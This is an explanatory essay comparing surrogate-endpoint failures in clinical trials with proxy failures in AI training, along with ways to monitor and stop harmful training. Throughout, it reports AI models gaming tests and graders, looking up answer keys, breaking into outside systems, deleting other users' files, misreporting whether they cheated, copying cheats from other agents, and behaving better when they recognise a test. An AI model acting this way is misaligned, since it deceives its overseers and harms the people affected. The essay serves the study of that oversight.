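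The measures recorded whether people liked an answer at the time, which is weak evidence of whether it helped them later. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." The measures were also totals across users, which could look good if most people were mildly pleased and a few got dangerous encouragement. In a copy of the same statement kept by Longterm Wiki, OpenAI noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default could not suit them all. If the update had seriously harmed one in a thousand of those users, it would have harmed 500,000 people.

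The incident is clear evidence of a poor proxy but only suggestive evidence of unequal harm, because OpenAI did not publish results for different kinds of user. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment better indicates who might be at risk. Warm models made 6.8 percentage points more errors than the originals on plain questions, and 11.9 points more when the user also expressed sadness.

### Protecting smaller groups

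Training for whichever group is doing worst can protect a minority. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) used people's comparisons to group those with similar preferences, trained a reward model for each group, and then trained a language model to raise the lowest group's score. The minority's win rate, the share of comparisons in which the new model scored higher on the minority's reward, improved by more than 33%, and the majority did not do worse.

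Protecting a minority of users often lowers the average score. In the medicine example with a 2-point warning, treating the two groups equally means giving the short answer two thirds of the time. Each group then gets 0.67 points on average. If everyone got the short answer, the majority would get 1 point and the minority none, for an average of 0.8. Equal treatment therefore lowers the average by 0.13 points. This may be well worth it, but developers have to decide how large a drop to accept.

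These methods also protect only the groups that someone has identified. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained image and text classifiers to do better on their worst-performing group, raising that group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points while keeping average accuracy high. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the method's guarantee covers only groups specified in advance, so developers who had not thought of gullible users as a group would not have protected the 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

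Personalization could avoid the trade-off. If the chatbot knew who had the risky condition, it could give the warning to those users and the short answer to everyone else, for an average of 1.2 points. But Williams and colleagues' model also personalized its answers, using what it knew about users to earn approval from the vulnerable ones. Personalization helps only if each user's feedback is a good measure of what benefits that user.

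AI training can therefore also affect users differently, but it has only a loose counterpart to the unequal doses that patients with the same medical target receive. Developers don't train a model harder for a user who responds badly. However, a fixed KL penalty lets a model change more on questions where the proxy scores vary more. If the scores are normally distributed, doubling their spread quadruples the KL divergence, so errors on those questions could do more damage. This follows from the formula, but nobody has shown that it harms particular users.

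Differences between users should be easier to study than differences between patients, because researchers can give a model the same question twice and change only the description of the user. Williams and colleagues did this to compare a model's reasoning about susceptible and ordinary users. Doctors have to infer individual effects from groups, since a patient cannot go back and start over on the other treatment.

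## What can an AI do to its measure that a patient's body cannot?

A trained AI can find ways to earn a high score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. Training strengthens whatever behavior scored well, so a coding model that once passes its tests by altering them becomes more likely to alter them again. A patient's body does not learn to produce good readings, because insulin lowers glucose by chemistry and no organ is rewarded for a low HbA1c result.

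Selection also happens inside patients, as when HIV evolves resistance to the drugs that suppress it. But this selection favors virus that survives treatment, not virus that looks good on a test, so viral load rises and the doctor can see that the drugs are failing.

People can game medical measures. A patient can write down false glucose readings, and drug companies search for compounds that improve a marker. Torcetrapib reached a large trial because it raised HDL, so the search for a good reading happened in the laboratory before any of the trial's patients took the drug. In this respect, a model in training is more like the drug industry than like a patient.

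### How stronger systems find more flaws

A model learns to cheat in training if the test has a flaw, the model exploits it at least once, and the exploit scores better than the model's honest attempts. More capable models are more likely to carry out the exploit. Suppose the exploit takes ten actions in a row, such as finding the test files, working out what they check and writing code that returns the expected answers. A model that gets each action right half the time succeeds in about one attempt in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). One that does so 90% of the time succeeds in about 35%. In 300 attempts, training would probably never reward the weaker model for this exploit, but it would reward the stronger one about 100 times.

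Stronger models can also find flaws on purpose. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes how earlier systems usually found exploits by trying things at random, whereas recent ones often reason about how people will evaluate them. Rogero's September 2026 review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives examples of both. One early system drove a boat in circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing a race. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked online for the answer key. It decoded the key in two runs and failed to recover it in sixteen. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

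A model blocked from cheating in one way often tries another. When developers at Qwen, a Chinese AI lab, blocked certain commands for fetching code from the internet, their agents tried others. Telling a model not to cheat may not help much either. In one set of runs in 2025, the evaluator METR found cheating 80% of the time with the original instructions, 80% when it added "Please do not cheat" and 70% when it added "Please do not reward hack."

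Training can also make a model follow the grader instead of its instructions when the two conflict. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the model o3 strongly favored the grader, and did so more as training continued.

Unlike a drug that kills a patient, an AI usually needs skill to do serious damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a paper from March 2026, presents a model in which random or simple behavior is safe and catastrophes come from competence. One of its examples is a coding agent for an electricity grid, which would need considerable skill even to get a software change accepted. The paper describes most earlier examples of reward hacking as benign, but the attack on Hugging Face four months later was not benign.

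Greater capability can also reduce cheating, because a model that can solve a task honestly has less to gain from a trick. Rogero cites a benchmark on which some models that did not cheat on standard tasks began cheating on harder versions. How much a model cheats may therefore depend on how hard the task is for it, as well as on how capable it is.

### How often current models cheat

Cheating rates differ widely between current models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing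 a boundary the model should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Both belong to their developers' latest generation, so capability alone does not determine the rate. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences among the best models may not mean much, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be noise. A low rate doesn't prove that a model behaves well elsewhere, since it might detect a test and behave better than in ordinary use.

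Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a narrower range. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to find a hidden string by hacking a simulated system within set rules. All five models tried to break the rules at times. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which made 67 attempts in 475 runs. These are minimum figures, because AISI used another AI to detect the attempts, which may have missed some.

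AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating, and concluded that training methods substantially affect how often models cheat. Rogero reports that two other evaluators generally found more cheating in more capable models, though OpenAI's models were an exception in one case and Anthropic's in the other. A third evaluator found less cheating in more capable models. The evidence that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways is much stronger than the evidence that they cheat more often.

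Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside server to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. A faulty glucose meter, by contrast, stays faulty in the same way while the doctor investigates it.

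### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents, models that carry out tasks largely on their own, can copy each other's tricks, whereas one patient's misleading blood test does not make the next patient's test misleading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could break its instructions by writing code just to pass the test.

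In several experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work before submitting their own. These results come from experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Record shows a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
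| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the last one | 70% |
| New problem, after an empty record on the last one | 32% |

The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, so catching a cheat did not stop other agents from learning it. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the word "accepted" as permission, and that the record also shows them a method that passes the test. Both probably matter, since agents copied the same cheat more often when only its label changed to "accepted," but many copied it even when the label was "rejected."

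Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbors. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

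Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one team experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, so the results do not show how often cheating starts on its own in commercial use.

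Something similar happened in a Google DeepMind case study, summarized by tbreak, of AI agents trying to prove mathematical statements. The agents solved 37 problems honestly before one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and the group "solved" the other 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the rest.

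It is harder to tell how much agents influenced each other in OpenAI's July incident. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Epoetin doses in CHOIR pose a similar problem, because the patients who received the most drug were also the sickest. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by controlling what each agent sees in the record.

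### Other differences between patients and models

Harm from AI training is harder to detect than harm in a medical trial because people disagree about what makes an answer good. ACCORD's committee could count deaths and see that more patients were dying under the strict target, and almost everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. An AI developer may have no comparable outcome to count, and if critics dispute a reward model's scores, neither the critics nor the scores are obviously right. Medicine has a milder version of this problem, as with the trade-off between transfusions and strokes in TREAT.

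Aggressively treating a body is safer than aggressively optimizing a model because the body regulates itself. When insulin drives glucose too low, a healthy person releases hormones that raise it again. These responses evolved because they helped people survive, so they often limit the damage. They have limits, though, and are often weaker in people who have had diabetes for many years. A language model has no such defenses. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, but it resists good changes as much as bad ones.

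Models are in some ways much easier to study safely than patients, since developers can experiment on copies and delete any that go wrong. Researchers can also deliberately give models opportunities to misbehave. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) puts loopholes in computer tasks so that a program can automatically detect when a model uses one. No ethics committee would let doctors hide a hazard in a patient's treatment to see what happened. If a released model turns out to be harmful, its developer can restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, though this doesn't undo what happened to users in the meantime.

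Identical copies make an AI easier to test, but they also share its errors. If a drug has a 1% chance of killing each patient, independently of the others, about 10 of every 1,000 patients die. Now suppose a model update has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that harms every user. The expected number harmed among 1,000 users is also 10, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. A small trial run would very likely reveal such a flaw, and one fix would remove it from every copy. A flaw that appears only in rare situations is more worrying, because the model may be in use around the world before anyone sees it. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives this scale of deployment as one reason a failing proxy matters more in AI than when a single person follows it.

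### Do proxies fail for the same reason everywhere?

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that one mechanism explains why proxies fail in biology, institutions and AI. To reduce the number of rats in Hanoi, French officials paid people for rat tails in 1902. Some residents started breeding rats, which was a cheap way to produce tails but added to the number of rats.

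One proposal is that a proxy comes under pressure to fail when behavior is rewarded or selected according to it and the situation is complex enough to offer many ways of raising the proxy without serving the goal. Nobody has to intend to cheat. The pressure does not always lead to failure, because other forces can limit it. For example, a company that rewards its staff for meaningless figures may lose out to competitors.

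Addiction, as John and colleagues describe it, is an exception to the rule that bodies do not learn to improve their own readings. The brain uses bursts of dopamine as a rough measure of how valuable an action is. Some drugs trigger these bursts directly, so the brain strengthens the habits that lead to the drug, even when they ruin the person's health. This is fairly close to reward hacking because the brain learns from its own measure of success, whereas a pancreas does not learn to produce a better HbA1c.

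A single mechanism is a less convincing explanation for the trials. ARDS patients died on large breaths even though nothing in their lungs was competing to produce good oxygen readings. The large breaths would have injured the lungs even if nobody had measured oxygen, so this kind of side effect doesn't require selection for a good reading. That holds even though the doctors were arguably responding to the proxy, since they chose large breaths partly to keep blood gases acceptable.

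Different failures also need different remedies. A more accurate glucose meter reduces measurement error, but no improvement in measuring HDL would have made torcetrapib safe. This is a good reason to keep Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart's law separate, even if they sometimes share an origin. John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested their claim that more complex systems are more prone to failure. Their account describes AI training and drug development well, but it does little to explain why a particular treatment killed people.

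### What happens to things the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when optimizing an incomplete proxy is certain to do harm eventually. In its model, people value several features of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point a system can raise one feature only by lowering another.

If the system pushes the proxy to its maximum and settles there, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

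Their example is a service that recommends content. It has four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, and the service starts with 3 for revenue, 3 for engagement and 6 for each of the others. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the results could look like this:

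| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Losing the omitted features is not always bad overall, because the gains elsewhere might be worth more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for a condition that guarantees harm. Let s be a possible state of the world, U(s) its true value, and C(s) ≤ 0 the requirement that resources allow it. Their condition is that

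{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every value u.

A compact set here has limits in every direction and includes its boundary. Loosely, the condition means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The paper proves that, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough, pushing any incomplete proxy eventually brings true value down to any chosen level or below if and only if this condition holds.

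Neth objects that this condition is too weak, because in practice omitted features may not be able to fall that far. In one of Neth's examples, the world contains happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, neither can go below zero, and resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. True value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the system started with 3 of each, but rises slightly from 4 if it started with 2 of each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds in both cases.

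Neth argues that the condition is also too strong because it rules out any limit on how bad things can get. If true value has a lower bound, we can choose u below it. Every state that resources allow then qualifies, including states where some feature is arbitrarily low, so the set is no longer compact. Yet a proxy can do harm even if there is a worst possible outcome.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

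- Minimal Balance: in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present.

Under Minimal Balance, maximizing the proxy never gives the best result, and under Actual Balance it leaves people worse off than when they started. Actual Balance holds in the example that starts with 3 of each feature, but not in the one that starts with 2.

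Neth's conditions describe the harm more accurately, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. It states that losing a certain feature would be worse than the present, and the earlier theorem then shows that full optimization loses it. That theorem applies only when a system maximizes the proxy, and AI training usually stops long before that. Neth acknowledges that these results concern the long run, so a developer can't use them to predict whether the next week of training will help or harm.

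Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the features that the proxy omits fixed, or having people revise the proxy as circumstances change. Neth replies that both may require measuring what people used the proxy to avoid measuring. Stopping whenever things get worse overall is less demanding, but Neth points out that the harm may appear late and may have a cause other than the proxy.

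## Which practices from clinical trials would detect or limit such harm in AI?

Developers could detect much of this harm by training models for different lengths of time and comparing them on an outcome never used in training. Limiting the harm is harder, because somebody has to stop a training run while its scores still look good. In clinical trials, independent committees recommend when to stop, using rules written in advance. AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their work, but there is little evidence yet that this prevents harm.

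### Several intensities and one untouched outcome

As with blood pressure targets, researchers must test at least three doses to see an outcome improve and then get worse. Cancer doctors long used the highest dose patients could tolerate, assuming that more drug would kill more of the tumor. Since 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a program called Project Optimus to press companies to compare several doses in randomized trials.

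The AI version is easy to carry out. A developer can save copies of a model throughout a training run and test each one, as Gao and colleagues did to find where the gold score peaked. But the outcome must not be used in training, and developers sometimes use it by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes such mistakes with the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers read it for signs of bad intentions, and a model penalized for what it writes there may learn to hide them. Redwood Research thinks the damage is small so far because the affected models aren't very dangerous.

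Using a test to choose the best copy also makes the test a less independent check on that copy. If 20 copies are equally good and the test's errors are independent and normally distributed, the top scorer will look, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations better than it is. Developers therefore need to test the copy they choose on a second set of questions.

Suppose serious errors occur in 5% of answers, and further training raises this to 6%. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the increase needs about 8,000 answers from each version. That is feasible for a chatbot, at least when answers are easy to check. If the harm affects only 2% of users, though, a random sample would need 400,000 conversations to include 8,000 from those users. Recruiting testers from that group is much cheaper.

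### Monitoring boards and stopping rules

A trial's monitoring committee usually consists of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the treatment. They see the results for each group during the trial, and the investigators usually don't. The committee's statistical rules have to allow for repeated looks at the data. If a treatment does nothing and the committee applies an ordinary 5% test at five equally spaced reviews, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

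One common solution, proposed by O'Brien and Fleming in 1979, demands much stronger evidence early on. At review k of five, the difference between groups must exceed

2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors

The stopping threshold falls from 4.56 standard errors at the first review to 2.04 at the last, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Committees often accept weaker evidence for harm than for benefit, because delay exposes patients to further harm.

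As in a clinical trial, an AI developer could decide before training to stop if false answers rise by two percentage points at two successive checks, regardless of the proxy reward. A rule that gave testers' objections a fixed weight would have made it harder for OpenAI to release the 2025 GPT-4o update that flattered users.

Outside monitoring has made some progress. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR saw the evidence, as a trial committee would, but its readers cannot check it, whereas a trial's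 results normally become public at the end.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. These tasks are close to those of a trial's monitoring committee, but they do not include recommending when to stop a training run. Trial committees can usually only recommend stopping, but a sponsor that ignored a recommendation would have to answer to regulators and ethics boards.

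### Bands and caps

With a target band, doctors reduce treatment when a marker overshoots it, as British kidney doctors do when hemoglobin passes 12 g/dL. Patients who respond poorly to the drug may never reach the band, so they also need a maximum dose to protect them.

KL limits and early stopping are the usual caps in AI. But a KL limit applies to an average, so a rare answer can still become far more common, as in the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors.

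A stricter cap limits how much more likely any single answer can become. In 2016, the researcher Jessica Taylor described a "quantilizer," which picks at random from, say, the top-scoring tenth of the starting model's answers. No answer can become more than ten times as likely as before. If disastrous answers originally appeared once in a million times, they now appear at most once in 100,000, however badly the proxy overrates them. Generating ten answers and picking the highest-scoring one has the same limit.

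The cap gives weaker protection when an agent makes many decisions in a row. If each of five steps can become ten times as likely, the whole sequence can become 100,000 times as likely. The protection also depends on the starting model rarely doing serious harm.

### Checking a surrogate across many trials

The usual test of a surrogate, as in the breast cancer example, is whether trials with larger effects on the marker also have larger effects on the outcome. These five invented trials tested drugs of the same class:

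| Trial | Fall in the marker | Deaths prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 13 |
| D | 4 | 15 |
| E | 5 | 21 |

The correlation is 0.99, and the best-fitting line is

deaths prevented = 4.2 × fall in the marker − 0.6

If another drug lowers the marker by 4 points, the line predicts that it will prevent about 16 deaths. The 95% prediction interval is 12 to 20, if we treat the five results as exact.

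Now suppose the other drug belongs to a new class and also damages the heart, killing 20 patients per 1,000. Overall, it causes about 4 extra deaths. That result is far outside the interval, which reflects only the scatter among drugs already tested. Torcetrapib failed in much this way, although its effect on LDL would have been a good sign in a statin trial.

A surrogate that works for one disease can also fail for another. The Institute for Progress gives the example of progression-free survival, the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies. It predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer partly on the basis of progression-free survival, then withdrew that approval after later trials found no effect on overall survival.

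Many surrogates in use have never passed this test. A 2024 review of 37 markers used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer found no published meta-analysis for 22 of them, and only three had consistently strong associations with patients' outcomes. *Confirming Hope*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the FDA's public list has more than 200 accepted surrogates but does not give the strength of the evidence for each.

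One trial, however large, is not enough to validate a surrogate. Suppose a drug prevents 5 deaths per 1,000 patients, lowers HbA1c by 1 point and adds 2 kilograms of weight. "Five deaths prevented per point of HbA1c" and "two and a half per kilogram gained" fit this trial equally well. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in general form and sets out what must hold for earlier data to predict a new trial. The markers must capture the treatment's whole effect, much as Prentice required, and this can fail with a new drug. Similar patients with the same marker values must also have the same average outcomes as before, which can fail when other care changes.

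AI developers can treat each training run as a trial and compare the gain in proxy reward with the gain in a held-out outcome. They can complete dozens of runs in the time a clinical trial takes to recruit a few patients. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, the usual shortcut, measuring how accurately a reward model ranks answers, predicted real improvement poorly. Even if the two gains correlate well across reinforcement learning runs, they might not with a different training method.

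### Perplexity as a limit on AI

This problem is central to a recent dispute over how to limit AI's abilities. A language model first learns to predict text, in pretraining, and then learns to solve problems and help users, largely through reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining. Its logarithm, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, and a better model would have a lower one.

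*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure and published the company's own figures for 13 models tested on OpenAI's internal code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

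Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would move as safeguards improved. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, thought that moving the limits in this way amounted to no limits.

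*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in return but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect the capability that reinforcement learning adds. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a loss limit set between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

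Kaplan also warned that developers could very easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch obvious tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training the model to bring out hidden abilities. Subtler changes might be hard to classify as cheating.

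The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. He reports evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. The shift would be like doctors responding to a cap on one drug's dose by prescribing more of a riskier drug.

Different companies' scores are also hard to compare, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so a simple comparison would put them closer to a shared limit than they should be. Dividing the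 total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this particular distortion.

Larsen and colleagues still favor a perplexity limit because it would slow progress and give companies a standard to improve. But they worry that unused discoveries would accumulate and cause a sudden jump if someone lifted or broke the limit. Kaplan wants developers to also track the finished model's abilities, how well it evades monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki's proposal allowed for other measurements from the start, so the two positions are closer than they seem. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* suggests that perplexity registers gains from more efficient algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. A perplexity limit looks useful alongside other limits but too easy to get around on its own.

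### Trials that randomized the marker

Investigators can test which of two markers is the better target by randomly assigning which one doctors pursue. The ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial did this in septic shock, where doctors give fluid and drugs until enough blood seems to reach the tissues. Many judge this by lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. But lactate can stay high for other reasons, such as a liver that clears it slowly, and a doctor trying to lower it may keep giving fluid the patient no longer needs.

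The alternative marker was capillary refill time. A doctor presses a glass slide against the patient's fingertip for ten seconds, releases it and times how long the color takes to return. More than three seconds is abnormal. The test is crude, but refill time can respond to treatment within minutes.

Hernández and colleagues (2019) enrolled 424 patients at 28 intensive care units in five South American countries. For eight hours, doctors in one group checked capillary refill every 30 minutes and tried to make it normal, while doctors in the other group checked lactate every two hours and aimed for a normal level or a fall of more than 20% between checks. Both groups used the same sequence of treatments.

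Within 28 days, 74 patients (34.9%) in the refill group had died, compared with 92 (43.4%) in the lactate group. The hazard ratio was 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.02, so the benefit could plausibly have been large or absent. The refill group received about 400 milliliters less fluid over the eight hours and had slightly less organ failure after three days. The refill group was also checked more often, which might explain part of the difference.

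ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 (2025) was larger, with 1,467 patients at 86 hospitals in 19 countries, but it made a different comparison. For six hours, doctors treating one group tried to make capillary refill normal, using blood pressure and ultrasound of the heart to decide whether each patient needed fluid, a drug to tighten the blood vessels or a drug to strengthen the heartbeat. The other group received usual care.

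The main outcome compared patients from the two groups in pairs, first on survival, then on time spent on machines and drugs that support vital organs, and then on length of hospital stay. Patients on the protocol won 48.9% of the comparisons and those on usual care won 42.1%, a win ratio of 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33). The rest were ties. But death rates were almost identical, at 26.5% and 26.6%. Nearly four fifths of the protocol's lead came from less time on organ support, which is weaker evidence because doctors knew each patient's group and decided when to stop the support.

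The second trial did not confirm that targeting refill saves lives. It does not directly contradict the first trial, because its comparison group did not follow a protocol that targeted lactate. It also changed both the marker and the method of choosing treatments, so either change could explain its benefit.

An AI developer could train some copies of a model with users' immediate ratings as the proxy and others with their ratings a week later, using the same method and KL budget for all of them. A held-out outcome would then show which proxy worked better. Shang and colleagues' comparison of 13 reward models was a small version of this. If the developer also changed the training method, it would be unclear which change made the difference, the same ambiguity as in the second ANDROMEDA trial.

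### An experiment to separate the causes

A single AI experiment could distinguish between the causes of harm that were hard to separate in ACCORD. It would compare two training methods that raise the same proxy reward, such as reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on the highest-scoring of many sampled answers. Researchers would run each method five times from the same starting model and save a copy whenever the average proxy reward passed one of five preset levels, producing up to 50 models.

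Experts with plenty of time would then judge whether each answer solved the user's problem, without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers would pair each question with descriptions of several kinds of user. They would also test the models on skills unrelated to the training.

Suppose that with a perfect proxy, reaching the highest reward level would mean 10 more problems solved per 100. These invented results show what each cause would produce at that level. The last two columns split method A's users into groups of 90% and 10%.

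| Cause | Method A | Method B | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy misleads at high levels | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Side effects of method B | +10 | −5 | +10 | +10 |
| Heterogeneity between users | +5 | +5 | +8 | −22 |
| Random error in the proxy | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Results at the lower reward levels provide a further check. If the proxy is misleading, both methods should improve the outcome at first, then make it worse once the proxy reward passes about the same level. If the proxy has normally distributed random error, the gains should be smaller but should not reverse, and averaging several independently trained reward models should recover some of the lost improvement. If method B has side effects, its disadvantage should grow with further training, and unrelated skills may also decline.

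Reward hacking could produce the first pattern, or the second if only one method found the exploit. Researchers could identify it by planting detectable loopholes in some tasks, as Efroni does. Real results would probably have several causes at once, so they would be less tidy than the patterns in the table.

Besides matching the methods on average proxy reward, the researchers should compare the whole spread of scores, because one method might raise every answer's score a little while the other raises a few scores a lot. They should also report runs that never reach the highest level. Dropping those runs would leave only the models that responded well to training, the same kind of selection that made ACCORD's results by achieved HbA1c hard to interpret.

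Detecting a fall from 60 to 55 problems solved per 100 takes about 1,500 judged answers per version. Testing ten combinations of method and level, plus the starting model, would take about 17,000 judgments, and reliable results for each user group would take more. Variation between training runs could raise these numbers. Shenfeld and colleagues have already done part of this work by comparing two methods at similar scores.

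### Slow, disputed and staged outcomes

Meaningful outcomes can take too long to measure. The Institute for Progress reports that researchers began trying in 2013 to qualify bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials, and that the FDA accepted it in December 2025, even though decades of trial data already existed. An AI company may replace a model several times in that period. It could keep a small, randomly chosen group of consenting users on an older version and compare them with users of the newer one over several months, but the newer model might already have caused harm by the time the results came in.

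People also disagree about which outcomes are good. A stopping rule can cover harms that nearly everyone recognizes, such as false medical advice or deleted files, and leave out disputed questions such as how blunt a chatbot should be. That makes the rule easier to enforce, but training could still make the model worse in ways the rule does not cover. For disputed outcomes, developers can at least publish each group's judgments instead of one average.

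The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Pachocki expects future models to recognize tests more often, and today's main auditing methods to weaken further. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If further training raises the share of tests it recognizes from 50% to 90%, measured cheating falls from 5% to 1%. A stopping rule based on those tests would let training continue, even though the model still cheats on 10% of ordinary tasks.

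Developers can reduce this error by checking random samples of ordinary use, with safeguards for users' privacy. They can also randomly assign some users to a new version before releasing it to everyone, and directly count harms such as deleted files. Those users would bear some of the risk, as patients do in a trial, so they would need to consent, and an independent board would need the power to end the test.
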